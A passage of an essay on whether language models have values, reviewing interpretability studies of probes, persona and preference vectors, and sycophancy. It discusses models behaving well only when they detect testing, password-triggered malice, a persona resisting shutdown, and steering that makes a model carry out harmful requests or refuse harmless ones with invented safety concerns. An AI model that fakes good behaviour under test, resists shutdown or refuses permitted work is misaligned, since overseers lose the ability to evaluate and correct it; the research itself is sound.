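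Chalmers proposes to read attitudes from the network itself, a programme he calls propositional interpretability. It has a precedent in radical interpretation, the problem of working out from scratch what a stranger believes, wants and means. Davidson allowed the interpreter to use only behaviour, while Lewis allowed all the physical facts. Chalmers would use the computational facts about an AI system, including its weights, activations and history, along with relevant facts about its environment. Ideally, this would produce a "thought log" of the system's attitudes as they change. A chess program's log might record the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move wins, and then the goal of making that move.

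Chalmers mainly argues that a complete account of a model's computation might let us predict its every word and still leave us unable to say why it acted as it did. Goals and beliefs give reasons that people can follow, and they apply across systems with different designs. But Chalmers also finds it plausible that desiring something partly consists in tending to do what one believes will bring it about. If so, behaviour limits which internal states can count as desires. A state that never tended to bring about honesty would not be a desire for honesty, even if researchers had labelled it as one.

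Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that methods for reading inner states are too fragile to support this programme. Their central example is Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it for some purpose. A lawyer may accept that a client is innocent for the length of a trial without believing it. Both states guide action and have to fit with the person's other commitments. We tell them apart by changing the circumstances, because belief responds to evidence and stays fairly constant across contexts, while acceptance depends on practical stakes. A probe trained to separate true statements from false ones isn't designed to detect this difference. The same problem arises for values. A model told to play a ruthless negotiator may adopt ruthless standards for one conversation, and a high projection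 onto the corresponding trait direction during that conversation would not show that it holds those standards elsewhere.

Behaviour can also tell researchers what to look for inside a model. Friedman and Duede give the example of neuroscientists studying fish that sense their surroundings with weak electric fields. The neuroscientists had tested the fish with signals that covered the whole body. After watching the fish hunt, they realised that such signals mainly come from other fish, while prey affects only a small area. They then tested signals that covered only a small area and found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. For language models, Friedman and Duede recommend varying the training, the prompts, the available tools and the earlier conversation. They describe experiments by Geng and colleagues in which models gave their view on banning single-use plastics and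 then chose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models had debated or read about such questions, both their stated views and their choices shifted. A measurement taken at the start of a conversation may therefore misdescribe the model later in that conversation.

These are strong reasons not to rely on a probe tested in one setting, but they don't show that behaviour defines values. Friedman and Duede mostly set aside whether models have mental states and ask what evidence would let people predict and steer models. A representationalist could accept all their advice and also record activations in each of the varied settings. Friedman and Duede also acknowledge that a model may behave differently when it detects that someone is observing it, which is a problem for any method based on behaviour.

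### Two models that always give the same answers

Suppose two models respond identically to every possible input. One has an inner state that represents honesty and guides its answers. The other looks up its answers in a giant table, as in Smith and colleagues' example. An interpretationist, or a dispositionalist who counts only outward behaviour, would say that the two models have the same values. A representationalist would say that only the first values honesty, because nothing in the table represents honesty. A functional-role theorist would probably agree, since no state in the table plays the role of a preference, but would say that two ordinary networks have the same values if different circuits play the same roles in each.

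Schwitzgebel's "superficialism" takes account of inner reactions as well as outward behaviour. His aliens share both with us, but the table may have no inner reactions. If so, it would match only the outward part of the stereotype for valuing honesty, and he could call it an in-between case.

The most awkward verdict comes from defining a value as one particular vector. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the persona vector was (3, −1), and the activation (2, 2) had a projection of 1.26. Suppose an engineer rotates all the model's activations by a quarter turn, and changes each layer so that it undoes the rotation before computing and restores it afterwards. The model gives exactly the same answers as before. Its activation is now (−2, 2) and its persona vector is (1, 3), which again give 1.26. But the original vector now gives

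(3·(−2) + (−1)·2) / 3.16 = −2.53

If the trait were the original vector, the engineer would have removed it without changing any of the model's answers or any step of the underlying computation. So even for models with the same architecture, a representational definition has to identify a direction by its role, as functional-role theories do.

In practice, nobody can check that two models agree on every input. If they agree on a million prompts but work differently inside, the internal difference is a reason to expect them to disagree on other prompts. They might also change in different ways under further training. So even someone who accepts a behavioural definition has reason to examine the models' internals.

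### A malice direction that nothing uses

Suppose a model has a direction that separates malicious text from harmless text almost perfectly. The projection onto this direction is often high while the model is answering, but no later computation uses it, so steering along the direction or ablating it never changes what the model does. The model is helpful and considerate in every situation.

Schwitzgebel discusses a similar case about belief. A brain scan finds the sentence "giraffes are born six feet tall" in the part of Andi's mind that supposedly stores her beliefs. Yet Andi says that newborn giraffes are about three feet tall, and would be surprised if a zookeeper told her otherwise. Schwitzgebel concludes that she doesn't believe the sentence, despite the scan. By the same reasoning, the model isn't malicious. Interpretationists would agree, because attributing malice to the model doesn't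 help explain anything it does.

Representationalists can agree. The direction carries information about malice, so on an informational theory it may well represent malice, but a model can represent malice without valuing harm. Fodor's conditions require causal powers, which the direction lacks. Schwitzgebel reports that Mandelbaum sets a low bar for belief, under which someone could believe something while showing little of the usual pattern, but a state that influences nothing is a more extreme case. Friedman and Duede note that an unused direction for truth would be very unlike human mental life.

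Lewis's treatment of pain suggests one way to disagree. He imagined a madman whose pain has none of the usual causes or effects, but who is in pain because he is in the state that plays the role of pain in most people. If the same direction causes malicious behaviour in most models trained from the same base, someone could similarly argue that the unusual model is malicious even without the usual effects. Schwitzgebel thinks Lewis favoured a similar approach to attitudes, and rejects it. But even this argument depends on what the direction does in other models. Only a definition by projection alone would make the model malicious without any reference to effects, which is a good reason to reject such a definition.

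A direction that rarely affects behaviour is different from one that never does. If a model used a direction only when the prompt contained a certain password, and then tried to harm the user, it would have a malicious disposition with a narrow trigger. Dispositionalists would count this disposition as a value, though ordinary tests could easily miss it.

### Good behaviour only under test

The last model behaves well whenever it believes that someone is testing it and badly otherwise. A dispositional definition also covers what the model would do unobserved, so by that definition the model lacks the values it displays.

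Dispositional accounts already make exceptions for faking and duress. Schwitzgebel allows that someone may have a disposition that seldom shows, if special circumstances keep suppressing it. A model under test is like a person who is polite under threat. Schwitzgebel doesn't specify exactly which circumstances are normal, but people who ask about a model's values usually want to know how it will act when they rely on it. The circumstances they consider therefore have to include real use, even if the model spends most of its time in tests and one could argue that tests are its normal circumstances.

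The other views also deny that the model has good values, for different reasons. Interpretationists would look for beliefs and desires that make sense of both kinds of behaviour, such as a wish to be deployed and a belief that failing tests would prevent it. Representationalists and functional-role theorists would look for a state that leads to bad behaviour except when the model believes it is being tested.

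Researchers can test for deception without examining a model's internals. They can observe the model in real use, or design tests that it is unlikely to recognise. Friedman and Duede call for "severe" tests, which a model would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis about it were false. Suppose a deceptive model has a 95% chance of recognising each test, independently of the others, and misbehaves whenever it doesn't recognise one. The chance that it behaves well in all of 100 tests is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so a clean record would be strong evidence against this kind of deception. If it has a 99.9% chance of recognising each test, the chance of a clean record is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, so a clean record would be only very weak evidence.

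Behaviour can also help show why the model behaves well when tested. Researchers could convince it that they will discard the results of a test. If it behaves well in order to be deployed, its behaviour should get worse, because doing well on that test would no longer help it get deployed. If it has only learned to behave well whenever a prompt looks like a test, its behaviour should stay the same.

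These methods fail if the model recognises every test, and real use may provide evidence only after the model has done harm. The dispositional definition still applies, because there is still a fact about what the model would do if it believed nobody was watching. Researchers would need another way to discover that fact, and reading the model's activations might provide one. The reading would then be evidence of the disposition, and its accuracy would depend on how well it predicted the model's unobserved behaviour.

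## When an inner state counts as the model's own valuing

A language model that continues a villain's speech has to represent the villain's malice, because that malice affects which words come next. So does a model that summarises the speech or objects to it. None of these models need be malicious, just as someone can follow Richard III's schemes without wanting to harm anyone.

The malice direction in the earlier thought experiment was easy to dismiss because nothing in the model used it. It is harder to dismiss a direction that helps a model understand villains, since it carries information about malice and the model's summaries would probably get worse without it. But a model can use a representation of a value without having that value, so being used is not enough to make a state part of the model's own valuing.

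### What it takes to represent malice

Philosophers have proposed fairly precise criteria for representation. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes three that Jacqueline Harding proposed in 2023 for linguistic properties, such as whether a noun is plural. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use them in the right way to perform its task, and they must be able to misrepresent the property. A malice direction would meet the last criterion if, for example, a harmless joke could activate it by mistake.

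Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, makes the information criterion measurable. It uses mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z | R)

Here R is the inner state, z is the property and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Suppose half of a set of speeches are malicious, and the projection onto a malice direction is high for 90% of those and for 10% of the rest. Without the projection, the uncertainty about whether a given speech is malicious is 1 bit. Knowing whether the projection is high or low reduces it to −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits, so the projection carries 0.53 bits of information about malice.

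Mutual information is symmetric, so the speech also carries 0.53 bits about the projection, but it doesn't represent the projection. Yetman therefore adds three conditions for representation. The system must be able to exploit the information, exploiting it must enable robust behaviour related to the property, and the state must be part of the mechanism that produces that behaviour. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink its printer had in stock, but it doesn't represent the ink, because nobody uses the map for anything to do with ink. Robust behaviour needn't be successful. Someone who always follows the map upside down will reliably get lost, but the map still represents the streets.

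The model that summarises speeches could easily meet all these conditions for malice. But Yetman applies the conditions only to representations that are supposed to fit the world, and sets aside those that the world is supposed to fit. Suppose a host has a list of the people she wants at a party and a record of who came. If the record omits a guest, she corrects it, but if someone on the list is missing, she phones them. Beliefs are like the record, and values are more like the list.

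### From standards for belief to standards for value

The best-developed standards for finding attitudes inside a language model concern belief. Herrmann and Levinstein thought behaviour alone was poor evidence of what a model believes. Economists can learn what people believe by offering them bets, but a model can't collect winnings, and Herrmann and Levinstein weren't sure that models had preferences at all. They therefore proposed four standards for counting an inner state as a belief, which a state can meet to varying degrees.

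The first is accuracy, which means the state should usually mark true sentences as true, at least on subjects where the model ought to know the answer. Accuracy alone is not enough, because other properties correlate with truth in any convenient set of sentences. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that seemed to detect what a model believed. The probes had been trained on sentences without negations, such as "Paris is the capital of France". When the test included sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

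Coherence requires the readings to be consistent with one another. A model that believes the cup is to the right of the dog should also believe that the dog is to the left of the cup. Uniformity requires the same method of reading to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein report weak evidence against a single direction for truth, since the best direction seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. The last standard, use, requires the model to rely on the state when it decides what to write, as it would rely on a belief.

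Three of these standards carry over naturally to values. Coherence would mean that a model which ranks honesty above tact, and tact above speed, also ranks honesty above speed, and that rewording the options doesn't change the ranking. Uniformity would mean that the same method works for reading how the model values poems and how it values business plans. Use would mean that the state guides the model's choices.

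Accuracy is the exception, because researchers have no fact to check a value against, as they do for a belief about Paris. They can compare the state with the model's choices instead, but that treats the choices as the right answers and so brings back the circularity discussed earlier.

Use also needs to be defined more specifically, by how a state affects the model's choices. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs help a deceptive model as much as a truthful one, so knowing what a model believes doesn't tell us what it will do. The same is true of knowing that a model represents harm. Two models might both use a harm direction to choose between tasks, but one might avoid tasks that produce high activation along it while the other seeks them out. The direction would meet every criterion for representation in both models, but only the second model would value harm.

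*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes descriptive from evaluative representations. A model may represent ice cream as cold, which is descriptive, or as good, which is evaluative. The paper defines an evaluative representation as one of how favourable something is to the model in its current context. It sets three conditions for identifying such a representation: the internal state must predict what the model prefers across tasks and contexts, it must change when the model's evaluation of the same task changes, and steering along it must change what the model chooses.

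Emotion directions show why all three matter. Gilg and colleagues describe work by Sofroniew and colleagues that found 171 directions for emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The directions came from stories written about each emotion, and steering with them changed the model's text. A grief direction derived from stories about grieving characters primarily represents the concept of grief. Its effect on the text shows that the model uses this concept, but a good storyteller could do the same without grieving.

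### Finding a preference vector

Gilg and colleagues provide the best evidence so far that a language model contains an evaluative representation. They showed a model two tasks at a time, in random order, and had it pick one to complete. The 6,000 tasks came from five public collections and included real requests to chatbots, competition mathematics and requests for help with harmful acts.

They then looked for a utility for each task, a number that makes the observed choices as likely as possible. Their model of choice is named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats each option's appeal as varying around an average, μ, with a spread, σ, so that

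P(i chosen over j) = Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²))

where Φ turns a distance in standard deviations into a probability. If two tasks have utilities 1 apart and both spreads are 1, the model should pick the better one about 76% of the time. Adding 10 to every utility would leave all these probabilities the same, so the numbers say which tasks a model prefers but not whether it likes any of them.

Gilg and colleagues then trained a linear probe to predict each task's utility from the activation at the marker that closes the user's turn, before the model had written anything. They call the probe's weights the preference vector. They trained the probe on 4,000 of the tasks, held out 1,000 to tune the regression and another 1,000 to test it, and took the test utilities from a separate round of choices.

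The probes' predictions correlated with the utilities of new tasks at about r = 0.87 on Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 on the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, where 1 would be perfect. When the researchers left each of 14 topics out of training in turn and tested the probes on it, the correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87, respectively.

A probe could predict a model's choices well without finding any evaluation. For example, if the model usually prefers stories to requests for fraud, the probe would only need to recognise stories and fraud. To test this, Gilg and colleagues trained a second probe on the output of a text encoder, a separate model that represents a text's content as numbers. The encoder doesn't choose between tasks, so they used its probe to measure how well content alone predicts choices. The probes on Gemma and Qwen outperformed the encoder's probe, by a wider margin on unfamiliar topics. However,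 the encoder's probe was also trained on the utilities, and the researchers accept that it may have picked up some evaluation too.

The preference vector also separated true statements from false ones, with average readings about 1.9 standard deviations apart on Gemma and 1.3 on Qwen. This might mean that the models favour truth, or that the vector partly reflects something broader, such as whether a text is acceptable. Gilg and colleagues cite a study of another Qwen model that found a single axis for both valuing things and agreeing with statements, which makes the second reading plausible.

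### Changing the evaluation while the task stays the same

The second condition is that the reading changes when the model's evaluation changes. Gilg and colleagues paired each of 500 harmful requests with a harmless request on the same topic. They supplied an answer that carried out each request and took the preference vector's reading at the end of the answer. They did this once with the usual helpful assistant, using no special instructions, and once after telling the model that it was Damien Kross, a man who takes pleasure in suffering and finds constructive work disgusting. The table gives the average reading for the harmful requests minus the average for the harmless ones, on Gemma.

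| | Assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Preference vector | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

The preference vector scored the harmless version higher under the assistant persona and the harmful version higher under the evil persona. The text encoder, given the same conversations, scored the harmless version higher both times. A third persona, which claims to have experiences but does not enjoy cruelty, reduced the gap without reversing it, so adding a persona prompt is not enough to cause the reversal.

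This is good evidence that the vector tracks more than the topic, but the wording of the prompt may account for some of the change, because the encoder's reading also moved towards the harmful version, by 2.22 compared with 5.67 for the preference vector. The encoder can also reverse, as it did on true and false statements when a prompt told the model to lie. The clear reversal on harm appeared only on Gemma, and only after the supplied answer. On Qwen, and on both models at the end of the user's request, the gap shrank towards zero but did not change sign.

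Smaller changes gave more consistent results. When Gilg and colleagues told a model that it adored or hated cheese, changes in the probe's scores for tasks about cheese had a correlation of about 0.95 with changes in the model's choices. In another test, they changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography so that the character loved or disliked an activity. The task that matched the sentence came first among 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

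The probe's scores are hard to explain as a match between the wording of a task and a stated interest. To test this, the researchers made interests conflict. For example, they told the model that it loved cheese but found mathematics tedious, then offered it a mathematics problem about cheese. The problem fits one stated taste and goes against the other, and the prompt doesn't specify which should take priority. The probe's scores still followed the model's choices, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.88 in two versions of the test.

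### Changing the choice

For the third condition, Gilg and colleagues added the preference vector to the activations over a target task's words and subtracted it over the other task's. They did this at layer 23 of Gemma, for 150 pairs of tasks in both orders. The model chose the target task about 1% of the time at the strongest negative setting and about 99% of the time at the strongest positive setting. The change was never more than 6% of the typical length of an activation. A random direction of the same strength had no effect, so the result doesn't come from disturbing the model in general.

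The researchers chose this range of strengths after seeing the results, and they call it exploratory. But the effect is so large that a slightly different range would hardly change the conclusion for Gemma. The effect was also large when one task was harmful and the other was not.

Steering one task at a time was less effective. When both tasks were harmless, making one look worse could determine which one the model chose, but making one look better had only a small effect. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the model already valued most harmless tasks highly and had little room to value them more.

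The vector also affected what Gemma did when it had no choice of tasks. Positive steering raised the share of harmful requests Gemma carried out from 0% to 65%. With negative steering, it refused some harmless requests and made up safety concerns to justify refusing. Strong positive steering sometimes made it turn down ordinary work as beneath it, which would not be expected if the vector only controlled compliance. Both extremes produced refusals, for opposite reasons, which fits a scale from bad to good better than one from refusal to compliance.

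Steering had much less effect on Qwen, although the probe predicted Qwen's preferences better than Gemma's. In a small trial on ten pairs, steering shifted Qwen's choices by at most 6 percentage points, compared with 94 on Gemma, and making the intervention up to forty times stronger didn't help much. Gilg and colleagues suggest that Qwen's design, which sends each token through only some parts of the network, may interfere with steering at a single layer. That hasn't been shown, and of the two models, the vector has so far met all three conditions only on Gemma.

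Even in Gemma, choices depend on more than the vector. Removing it left 98% to 99% of them unchanged. Gilg and colleagues claim only that there is a direction that predicts and steers preferences, and they found others that predict preferences on familiar topics. If we defined Gemma's preferences as this vector, we would have to conclude that the model lost its preferences when the vector was removed but still made almost all the same choices.

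### One direction for several characters

If Gemma has an evaluative representation, we can ask whose evaluations it represents. Gilg and colleagues compared the assistant with six personas: the evil character, a mathematician, a power-seeking strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, and Aura, an AI that believes it has experiences. They measured each one's choices separately. The evil persona was the only one whose utilities correlated negatively with the assistant's (−0.15).

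They then applied the probe trained on the assistant to activations from each persona. Its scores correlated with the evil persona's utilities at +0.24. This correlation is weak, but it should have been negative if the probe only predicted what the assistant would like, because its scores would then match the evil persona's utilities no better than the assistant's own utilities do. For all 42 ways of training on one character and testing on another, the probe did better than the similarity between the two characters' preferences would suggest.

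Steering with the assistant's vector moved the average chance of choosing the steered task from about 5% to about 95% across the six personas. The same vector could make the evil persona choose a helpful task and the assistant choose a harmful one.

In open conversation, the vector's effect depended on the character. A judge rated the answers for evilness. Positive steering raised the evil persona's average rating from 3.1 to 4.9, but the assistant's rating stayed at the bottom of the scale at every steering strength. The vector therefore seems to represent whatever the current character favours, rather than evil or helpfulness itself.

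The phrase "my favourite" works similarly. It picks out different dishes for different speakers, and we can understand it without knowing what any particular speaker likes to eat. Likewise, the preference vector could be part of how Gemma values things without containing anything that Gemma values. To find out what a character values, a researcher would have to read the vector for many options and see which ones score highly. The resulting profile of readings would vary from character to character.

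The preference vector therefore differs greatly from a persona vector. A sycophancy vector, for example, identifies a kind of behaviour but doesn't show whether the model ranks flattery above frankness. The preference vector ranks options without showing what the ranking is based on, so finding out whether a model values honesty would require reading the vector on honest and dishonest options, in a range of situations and under more than one persona.

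One reason to doubt that the vector represents every character's preferences equally well is that probes are biased towards the character they were trained on. For pairs of personas other than the assistant, a probe's scores had an average correlation of 0.43 with the preferences of the character whose activations it was applied to, but 0.67 with those of the character it was trained on. So when a probe is trained on one character and applied to another, its scores reflect both characters' preferences, often the first character's more strongly.

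The second is that most of the evidence comes from personas created by a prompt, so the vector might measure how well a task fits the instructions. Gilg and colleagues counter that steering can make a persona choose tasks that its instructions tell it to avoid. They also tested versions of a smaller Llama model whose characters came from further training, without any persona prompt. A probe from the original model predicted the preferences of all eleven characters better than the similarity baseline did. One character had learned to hide malice in seemingly helpful advice. Its utilities correlated at −0.14 with the original model's utilities and at 0.25 with the probe's scores.

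However, the researchers got a very different result when they trained Qwen to be a sadist. The assistant's probe had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's preferences, and the sadist's probe had a correlation of +0.05 with the assistant's. Each probe worked well on the character it came from, with correlations of 0.94 for the assistant and 0.71 for the sadist. So the trained sadist's preferences could be read from its activations, but not along the assistant's direction. The Llama and Qwen experiments differ in model size and training, and nobody has yet shown which difference matters. A developer who relied on the assistant's probe to check whether training had changed a model's values could have missed the sadist's preferences.

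### Personas as the bearers of values

If the same direction gives different rankings for different characters, it may be a mistake to ask what the model values. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) consider which entity a language model's mental states would belong to, if it has any. They interpret the preference-vector study as showing that the vector tracks what the current persona prefers, not what the model prefers apart from any persona. Both worked on that study, so their interpretation is not independent.

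They use "persona" to mean a stable profile of dispositions that can recur in different conversations and that we can interpret as a character with fairly coherent beliefs, values and traits. This is narrower than any character a model can play. The helpful assistant is the clearest example. Another is the "evil" character that sometimes appears when developers train a model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, and the model becomes malicious about unrelated things.

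Roles can be much shallower. A model can talk like Charles Darwin, but Beckmann and Butlin see no reason to think that it has a Darwin persona. They cite experiments in which convincing historical roles left the model's representations of truth largely intact. They also describe two ways of playing Voldemort. An assistant playing the part still refuses harmful requests, but a model that has taken on the character more deeply does not. In the first case, the malice belongs to the part and the refusals reflect the assistant's values. Researchers can therefore tell a represented value from one that guides the model by making the character's wishes conflict with the assistant's and seeing which prevails.

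Beckmann and Butlin take seriously three views of what has the mental states. On the virtual-instance view, the states belong to the model as it runs in a single conversation. On the instance-persona view, they belong to the part of a conversation in which one persona is active. On the model-persona view, they belong to the set of mechanisms in the model that produce a given persona's behaviour wherever that persona appears.

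Suppose a conversation begins with the usual assistant and slowly turns into one with Aura, who says that she is conscious and doesn't want to be shut down. On the virtual-instance view, one mind has changed its values. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to Phineas Gage, the railway worker whose personality changed after an iron rod went through his head. Most people regard him as the same person despite the change. On the instance-persona view, a second mind with different values has replaced the first. On the model-persona view, Aura's mind already existed in the model, and a user who lost the conversation could find her again in a new one.

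The persona views have the advantage of attributing values to characters that can have coherent preferences. An assistant that turns into Aura halfway through a conversation does not have one consistent set of preferences, but each of the two characters may. Memory is a problem for these views, however. When Aura appears, she has access to everything the model has stored from the assistant's part of the conversation, which is odd for a new individual. If she exists across conversations, she remembers nothing from one to the next and may believe opposite things in two of them at once.

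The model-persona view also requires personas to be distinct. If characters blended gradually into one another, a model would have no definite number of them. Beckmann and Butlin have partial evidence that some are distinct. Models trained on bad medical advice and models trained on dangerous sports advice moved in very similar directions, as if towards the same character, and a model that has become evil during a conversation is hard to change back. But Beckmann and Butlin present this as a hypothesis, and claim only that the persona views cannot be easily dismissed.

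These views differ in what a reading can show. If values belong to a persona that recurs across conversations, a reading of the assistant in one conversation is evidence about the assistant in others, but if they belong to a stretch of one conversation, the reading may apply only to that stretch. On every view, a reading of the assistant gives little evidence about what the evil persona favours. It also doesn't show how easily that persona could appear, which matters to anyone deciding whether to release the model.

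### When a reading describes the user

A persona's values also needn't be visible in the activations all the time. Beckmann and Butlin tested this on Qwen 3 32B with the Assistant Axis, the direction that Lu and colleagues used to track drift from the usual persona. In a conversation that leads the model towards Aura, readings normally move away from the assistant's end of the axis. When Beckmann and Butlin held the model near that end while it wrote its answers, the readings during those answers stayed there, as expected, but the readings during the user's messages still drifted almost exactly as they had before.

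Beckmann and Butlin suggest that the model uses the axis to represent the user while it reads the user's words. If so, the same projection can reflect the model's persona at one moment and someone else's character at the next. A high malice reading during a user's threatening message might then show only that the model has understood the threat. A reading taken while the model writes is better evidence about its persona, though the model could still be writing a villain's dialogue.

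The persona does seem to survive these gaps. As a transformer reads and writes, it stores intermediate results for each token, which later tokens can draw on. In a second experiment, Beckmann and Butlin shifted the stored results for the model's earlier answers in the Aura conversation towards the assistant, leaving the text and everything else unchanged. When asked who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times before the edit and a language model all ten times after it. On twelve other questions, a judge's score for how much the answers resembled Aura fell from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9.

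These are small, preliminary experiments on one model and one conversation. They suggest that a persona persists as the model's readiness to return to it when it next writes, and that the model recovers the persona partly from its stored past. A value that belongs to the persona would presumably persist in the same way.

### A probe that learned from choices

The circularity objection applies to the preference vector too, because Gilg and colleagues used choices both to train the probe and to score it. The probe's correlation of 0.87 with Gemma's utilities means it accounts for about three-quarters of their variation (0.87² ≈ 0.76). By the study's standard, the remaining quarter is error in the probe or noise in the choices.

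The later tests are more informative because the probe was not trained on them. The researchers trained it only on the assistant, with no persona prompt, and nothing in its training required its readings to reverse under an evil persona or its weights to work for steering. These results support the claim that the vector is evaluative, but in each case the researchers judged success by what the model chose or by what they expected a character to choose.

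The vector might still correct some of the choices it was trained on, as a direction built from a judge's imperfect labels might correct some of those labels. If a model avoided a few tasks only because it suspected it was being watched, the probe might give those tasks high scores. But a probe with a correlation of 0.87 also makes many ordinary mistakes.

---

*This note is for the editor and is not part of the section.* I left out the detailed report of the emotion-concept study (S2). The researcher noted that the tool had marked the paper "not to be used" and left the decision to you, but I saw no decision. The section mentions the study only as Gilg and colleagues describe it, so it omits the activity rankings, correlations, Elo shifts and the finding on persistence. If you clear the source, these would fit before "Finding a preference vector".

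## Whether a direction carries the trait its label names

Gilg and colleagues tested whether their preference vector still tracked a model's preferences when the topic, prompt and character changed. Researchers often name persona vectors with less testing. They call a vector "evil", for example, because they built it from answers to prompts that asked for evil, so the name is a guess about what the vector contains. Tests of sycophancy and malice vectors found that they also respond to other things.

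### Three behaviours under one name

People use "sycophancy" to mean both flattering users and agreeing with them when they are wrong. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models treat these as the same. If a user says that 18 − 12 is 5 and the model agrees, that is sycophantic agreement, whereas agreeing with a user who says 6 is genuine agreement. In either case, the model may also call the user brilliant, which is sycophantic praise.

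The researchers used arithmetic problems and eight sets of simple factual statements. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly at least 80% of the time when nobody had offered an opinion, so ignorance could not explain why it agreed with a wrong answer. Praise has no correct answer to check against, so they had users introduce themselves as mathematics professors, which made it clearly excessive to call them brilliant for a simple subtraction.

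Vennemeyer and colleagues computed a direction for each behaviour as a difference of means, using the activations at the end of the response. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In Qwen3-30B, the cosine between the two kinds of agreement was about 0.99 in the early layers and fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, though the directions moved somewhat closer again after layer 30. The direction for praise stayed nearly at right angles to both, with a cosine below 0.2 at every layer.

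The early layers seem to encode agreement but not whether it is deserved. In Llama-3.3-70B, readings from the early layers identified nearly every disagreement, but misclassified 42% of sycophantic agreements as genuine and 51% of genuine ones as sycophantic. In the late layers, these error rates fell to about 7% and 6%.

Steering changed each behaviour with little effect on the other two. The table gives the average size of the change across the layers of Qwen3-30B, in percentage points.

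| Behaviour steered | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with false claims | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Agreement with true claims | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |

The separation was less clean in Llama-3.1-8B, where steering praise changed it by 38.8 points and another behaviour by 7.9.

The first direction doesn't seem to be just a direction for saying false things, although the two kinds of agreement also differ in whether the model's answer is true. If it were, steering towards it should also have made the model contradict users who were right, and it hardly did. The effects were much smaller on harder questions, which is a bigger worry. On a set of common misconceptions, such as a rumour about a military base under Denver airport, Qwen3-30B agreed with the user's misinformation 49.8% of the time. Strong steering either way moved this only to 45.3%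 or 52.7%, though it again barely affected agreement with true claims.

Vennemeyer and colleagues use a result by Nora Belrose to explain how earlier researchers could steer "sycophancy" with a single vector even if the behaviours under that label are separate. Even when the labels mix several phenomena, a difference of means overlaps with every direction that could linearly encode them. A vector built from a mixture will therefore tend to affect all the behaviours in it. So a vector that makes a model both more agreeable and more flattering is only weak evidence that agreement and flattery are one trait.

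### Agreement tested from both sides

Tests of a sycophancy vector usually check whether it makes the model agree less with users' opinions, but a vector that made the model disagree with everyone would also pass. To address this, *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) had users take each side of 25 topics in separate conversations with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A model that agrees both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats is probably just going along with the user.

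Testing both sides can also show that a model's agreement isn't sycophantic. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than films and rejected the opposite claim about as often, so it seems to have a stable preference for books, although the first result alone would look like deference. Buchan counted the model as sycophantic on a topic if it agreed with each side more than 60% of the time. Seven topics met this condition, most of them matters of taste such as tea and coffee. On established facts, such as the shape of the Earth, the model nearly always rejected the false statement and usually accepted the true one.

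Buchan then took the model's average activations just before it disagreed, subtracted its average activations just before it agreed, and steered with the difference at layer 8. Agreement on the sycophantic topics started at 93% and fell by 89%. Agreement with true statements of established fact started at 96% and fell by 14% (Buchan also gives 20%). The model became less likely to affirm that the Earth is round or that the moon landing was real. A test that used only the false statements would have missed this, because the model already rejected nearly all of them.

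The vector is therefore not specific to sycophancy, but it doesn't reduce all agreement equally. Buchan compared the subspaces, or sets of directions, along which sycophantic and non-sycophantic agreement each mostly vary. These overlapped much less than subspaces from a random split of the same activations (0.15 compared with 0.32, where 1 would mean they were identical), but the steering vector extended almost equally into both. The activations therefore contained a distinction between the two kinds of agreement that steering with this vector couldn't use.

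Behaviour predicted the effect of steering better than geometry did. For each topic, Buchan took the lower of the model's rates of agreement with the two sides, which is high only if the model often agrees with both. This number correlated with the size of the steering effect at 0.88, and at 0.84 on 12 new topics. The one exception was the ethics of zoos, where the model often agreed with both sides but steering reduced its agreement by only 24%, compared with a predicted 72%. Buchan suggests that training may have given the model a value on this topic that looks like sycophancy from the outside.

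The vector's effect also depended on the prompt. In the main test, the prompt told the model to answer as a friend chatting casually. With a neutral prompt, the model agreed on the sycophantic topics only 5% of the time even without steering. Under that prompt, Buchan applied the vector at half its earlier strength, and agreement with true facts fell from 100% to 70%. Under the friendly prompt it had fallen by only 3%. So the vector did more harm to true answers when there was almost no sycophancy to remove. These results come from one small model. Buchan tried Mistral-7B too, but steering had too little effect on it to test whether the vector was specific to sycophancy.

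### How the contrast fixes the meaning

Buchan's result seems to conflict with that of Vennemeyer and colleagues, who could steer sycophantic agreement almost on its own. The results differ because the responses were grouped differently. Vennemeyer and colleagues treated agreement with false claims and agreement with true claims as separate behaviours, so each vector could capture the difference between them. Buchan put all agreement in one group, so the vector mostly captured the difference between agreement and disagreement.

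A simple example shows how much this matters. Suppose a model's activations have one coordinate for agreement with false claims and another for agreement with true claims. The average activations are (1, 0) for the first kind of agreement, (0, 1) for the second and (0, 0) for disagreement. If we compare only agreement with false claims to disagreement, the vector is (1, 0), and steering along it leaves the second coordinate alone. If we pool the two kinds of agreement in equal numbers, the vector is

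½(1, 0) + ½(0, 1) − (0, 0) = (½, ½)

Subtracting this vector lowers both coordinates equally, even though the model keeps them perfectly separate.

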